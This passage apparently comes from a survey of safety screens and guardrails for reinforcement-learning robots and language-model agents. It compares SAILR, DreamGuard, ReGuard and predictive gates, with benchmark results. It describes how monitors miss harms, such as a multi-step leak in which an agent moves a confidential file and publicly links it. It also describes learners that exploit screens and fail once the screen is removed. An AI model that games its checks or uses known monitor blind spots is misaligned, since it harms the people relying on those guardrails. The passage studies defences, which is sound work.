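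reward lost ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

risk without the screen ≤ q₀ + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger the screen. The learner's return in the modified MDP is within ε of the best possible there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100. A P of 0.01 then reduces the return by at most 2, while a P of 0.5 leaves no guarantee. The risk bound needs a much smaller ε to be useful. If the best return is close to 100, a learner that achieves 99 per cent of it has an ε of about 1, which is too large for the bound to limit a probability.

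Both bounds rely on the screen always leaving an admissible action. Suppose a step gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the screen rejects every action. The learner gets 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 in total, which is more than it gets from a safe route with no reward. It therefore learns to enter that state and will fail once the screen is removed.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, and its backup policy was to brake. They estimated the risk either with neural networks trained on 10 million examples or by simulating the braking, using the robot's true mass in one version and half of it in another. All three versions beat Constrained Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method and a variant with a conservative critic on reward, safety after training and violations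 during training.

The other robot, a running half-cheetah, had to keep part of its body within a height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the same three methods. One version of SAILR predicted only the height at the next step. It had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe after the screen was removed, probably because the screen sometimes left no admissible action. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the screen.

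The theorem doesn't explain all of this success. The neural-network version used η = 0.08, for which the bound on risk is above 8, and the 16-step planner used η = 0.2. Wagener and colleagues also made screening easier by replacing the failure signal with a cost that started to rise before the robot reached the limit. When they restored the original signal for the circling robot, only the version with an exact model was both safe and successful. The learned critic, like Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, needed a margin around the limit.

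### When the backup is learned too

Newer systems focus on the dangerous states where both the critic and the backup policy have little data. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training physical robots, switches to the backup policy if the estimated risk is high or if the critic has too little data to support its estimate. Uncertainty therefore counts against an action, as it does in the screens that use pessimistic estimates. The backup policy learns from demonstrations in which people steer the robot away from near-failures, because a robot could damage itself by experimenting there. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robot arms, replaces Recovery RL's single risk estimate with a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop over several steps.

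Even when a critic predicts danger correctly, screening can fail because the backup policy does not recover. *SafeExplorer* (2026) measured how often learned backup policies recovered from the states in which they had to take over. In one representative run per robot, they succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on two robots, but only 70 to 91 per cent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A version of Recovery RL and two other methods failed on Ant, with 38,000 to 55,000 falls each. The learner kept entering unsafe states from which the backup failed to rescue it, and it never learned to avoid them. *SafeExplorer*'s method, which changes how the learner's policy is updated when the backup intervenes, remained effective.

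### Harmless steps that add up

Language-model agents can send emails, edit files and buy things. A screen for their actions is usually called a guardrail. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harm that builds up over several steps. An agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document.

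The leak is avoidable until the agent creates the link, so a screen can wait and block that last step. To do this, it needs a record of which file is in the folder more than an ability to predict harm. Prediction is essential when harm becomes unavoidable before it happens, as with the car and the wall.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail for such cases. They point out that most guardrails can only refuse an action, and that refusing to steer a fast car can itself cause a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, trains a monitor and a backup policy together. From text descriptions of the situation, the monitor learns to estimate the safety value used in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability (the smallest margin still to come). It does so by reinforcement learning, with the update

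Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)m + γ min{m, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where m is the margin after the action. If Q falls below zero, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

One test used a simulated shop where the agent could remove at most five items from its cart and had to get the total under $50 by checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first can make this impossible long before it overspends. ReGuard, a language model with 1 billion parameters, succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same model without the safety training succeeded with five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded with seven.

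In a simulated driving task, the ReGuard guardrail received a text description of the obstacles and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. When its backup policy drove the whole way, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. A guardrail given the car's exact position did so in 85.2 per cent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5 per cent. However, ReGuard's monitor wrongly approved 44 per cent of the proposed actions after which the backup policy would have failed.

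Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. It stopped the car, so there were few crashes, but the car reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail. They then gave this monitor a backup policy that, driving alone, reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs. The success rate hardly improved, because the monitor switched to the backup policy too late. This is the strongest evidence for look-ahead in these language-model tests, although ReGuard also had a different backup policy.

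Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver simulated by another language model. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, or from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. However, ReGuard was told the correct manoeuvre in this test and had to phrase it persuasively. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reports the real consequences of each action, which few office tasks have.

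### Early warnings from DreamGuard

Lin and colleagues' guardrail, DreamGuard, learns from recorded runs instead of a simulator. It keeps a compact summary of the run and updates it after every step. Before the agent acts, DreamGuard predicts the next summary and calculates two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up. Lin and colleagues train the second score with labels of 1 for the hazardous action and the step before it, 0.51 for two steps before the action and 0.26 for three steps before.

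DreamGuard combines the immediate score with two running averages of the build-up score. Without the weights, the combined score is 1 minus the product of the chances that each signal is a false alarm. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.61, so several weak signals can together trigger an intervention. Lin and colleagues set the threshold from the highest scores in runs known to be safe. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds.

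On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe runs. Lin and colleagues had trained DreamGuard on other runs from the same benchmark. The test may also have included as few as 27 unsafe runs, since 96.3 per cent is 26 out of 27 and the other guardrails' detection rates are also multiples of 1/27.

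DreamGuard did worse on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate dangers. It detected 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in up to 29.4 per cent of safe ones. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of leaks, break-ins and similar attacks, it intervened early in only 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs. This low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because blocking the hazardous action itself is still in time.

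A guardrail can also have a high rate of early intervention because it raises too many alarms. When Lin and colleagues removed DreamGuard's memory, early intervention on ASSE-Security rose to 61.7 per cent, but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 73.7 per cent. When they instead removed the prediction of the next state, detection stayed about the same and false alarms rose to 25.4 per cent. Predicting the next state therefore helped to distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

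In a test on a live agent with simulated tools, DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe cases handled safely from 9 to 35 out of 48, while harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 47 out of 52. The best rival method handled 32 of the unsafe cases safely, with the same number of harmless tasks completed as DreamGuard. DreamGuard only interrupts actions and doesn't propose safe replacements.

### Forecasts written by language models

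Many guardrails ask a language model to predict what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with three settings:

- **No Prediction:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Prediction-Informed:** the agent may request a forecast and may ignore it.
- **Prediction-Constrained:** a gate checks proposed actions and blocks those with a bad forecast. The agent then revises the action, and the gate checks it again.

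The same model normally served as both agent and forecaster. The tests covered digital office work and simulated household tasks. Each table cell gives the scores for No Prediction, Prediction-Informed and Prediction-Constrained, in that order. Digital scores run from 0 to 100, and household scores are percentages of runs.

| Model | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed safely |
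| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

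On digital tasks, the gate made all four models safer, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. Optional forecasts made two models slightly less safe. The agents requested a forecast in only 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs, so this setting partly measures whether agents ask for one.

The household results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast there, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. The forecasts can't have caused that, so differences of this size may be due to chance or to the changed set-up. Only two of the gate's effects on safe completion were larger, a rise of 12.6 points for Gemini and a fall of 7.1 points for GLM.

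The gate used about 850,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per digital task, 6.3 times as many as the agent alone. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many as the agent alone. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with SafePred, the guardrail on which Zhao and colleagues modelled their gate. In their live test, SafePred raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19 to 42 per cent but cut the completion of harmless tasks from 94 to 67 per cent.

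### Was the look-ahead at fault?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the current action or a later one would break a rule, up to the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks. Several models missed many more violations in later actions than in the current one, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high despite such misses because most actions are harmless. For example, if 5 of 100 actions break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 95 per cent accurate.

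The forecaster's task was harder than a screen's. Suppose an agent reads a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with personal data and confirms that it is done. The correct answers for the four steps are no, no, yes and no, so the forecaster has to predict what the agent will do and at which step. A screen only has to determine whether harm can still be avoided, and here it can be until the agent publishes. Poor scores on this test therefore don't show that a screen can't detect dead ends. The live tests didn't vary how far ahead the gate looked, so they can't show whether a longer look-ahead would have helped.

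In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the gate's forecasts. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. But four of the five kinds of corruption, including this one, left intact the forecaster's verdict of "risky" or "not risky", which the gate acts on. The safety gain could therefore persist because the gate was still using a real prediction, but the agent lost the explanation that would have helped it find an acceptable alternative. With Gemini as the agent, unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

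The fifth kind of corruption reversed the forecaster's verdict, so the gate blocked actions the forecaster had rated safe. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can do very little will break few rules, so the safety score alone can't show whether a forecast is good.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a trial run of the action in a copy of the environment. The gate could then check one step ahead almost perfectly, limited only by the safety rules it could test. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4 with trial runs, so better information about the next step can help a great deal. Qwen and GLM scored about the same with either method. Violations remained with all three models.

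One household run shows what can happen when a gate has no backup policy. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action. The forecaster's output recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent again proposed pouring, the strip was still live, but the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water.
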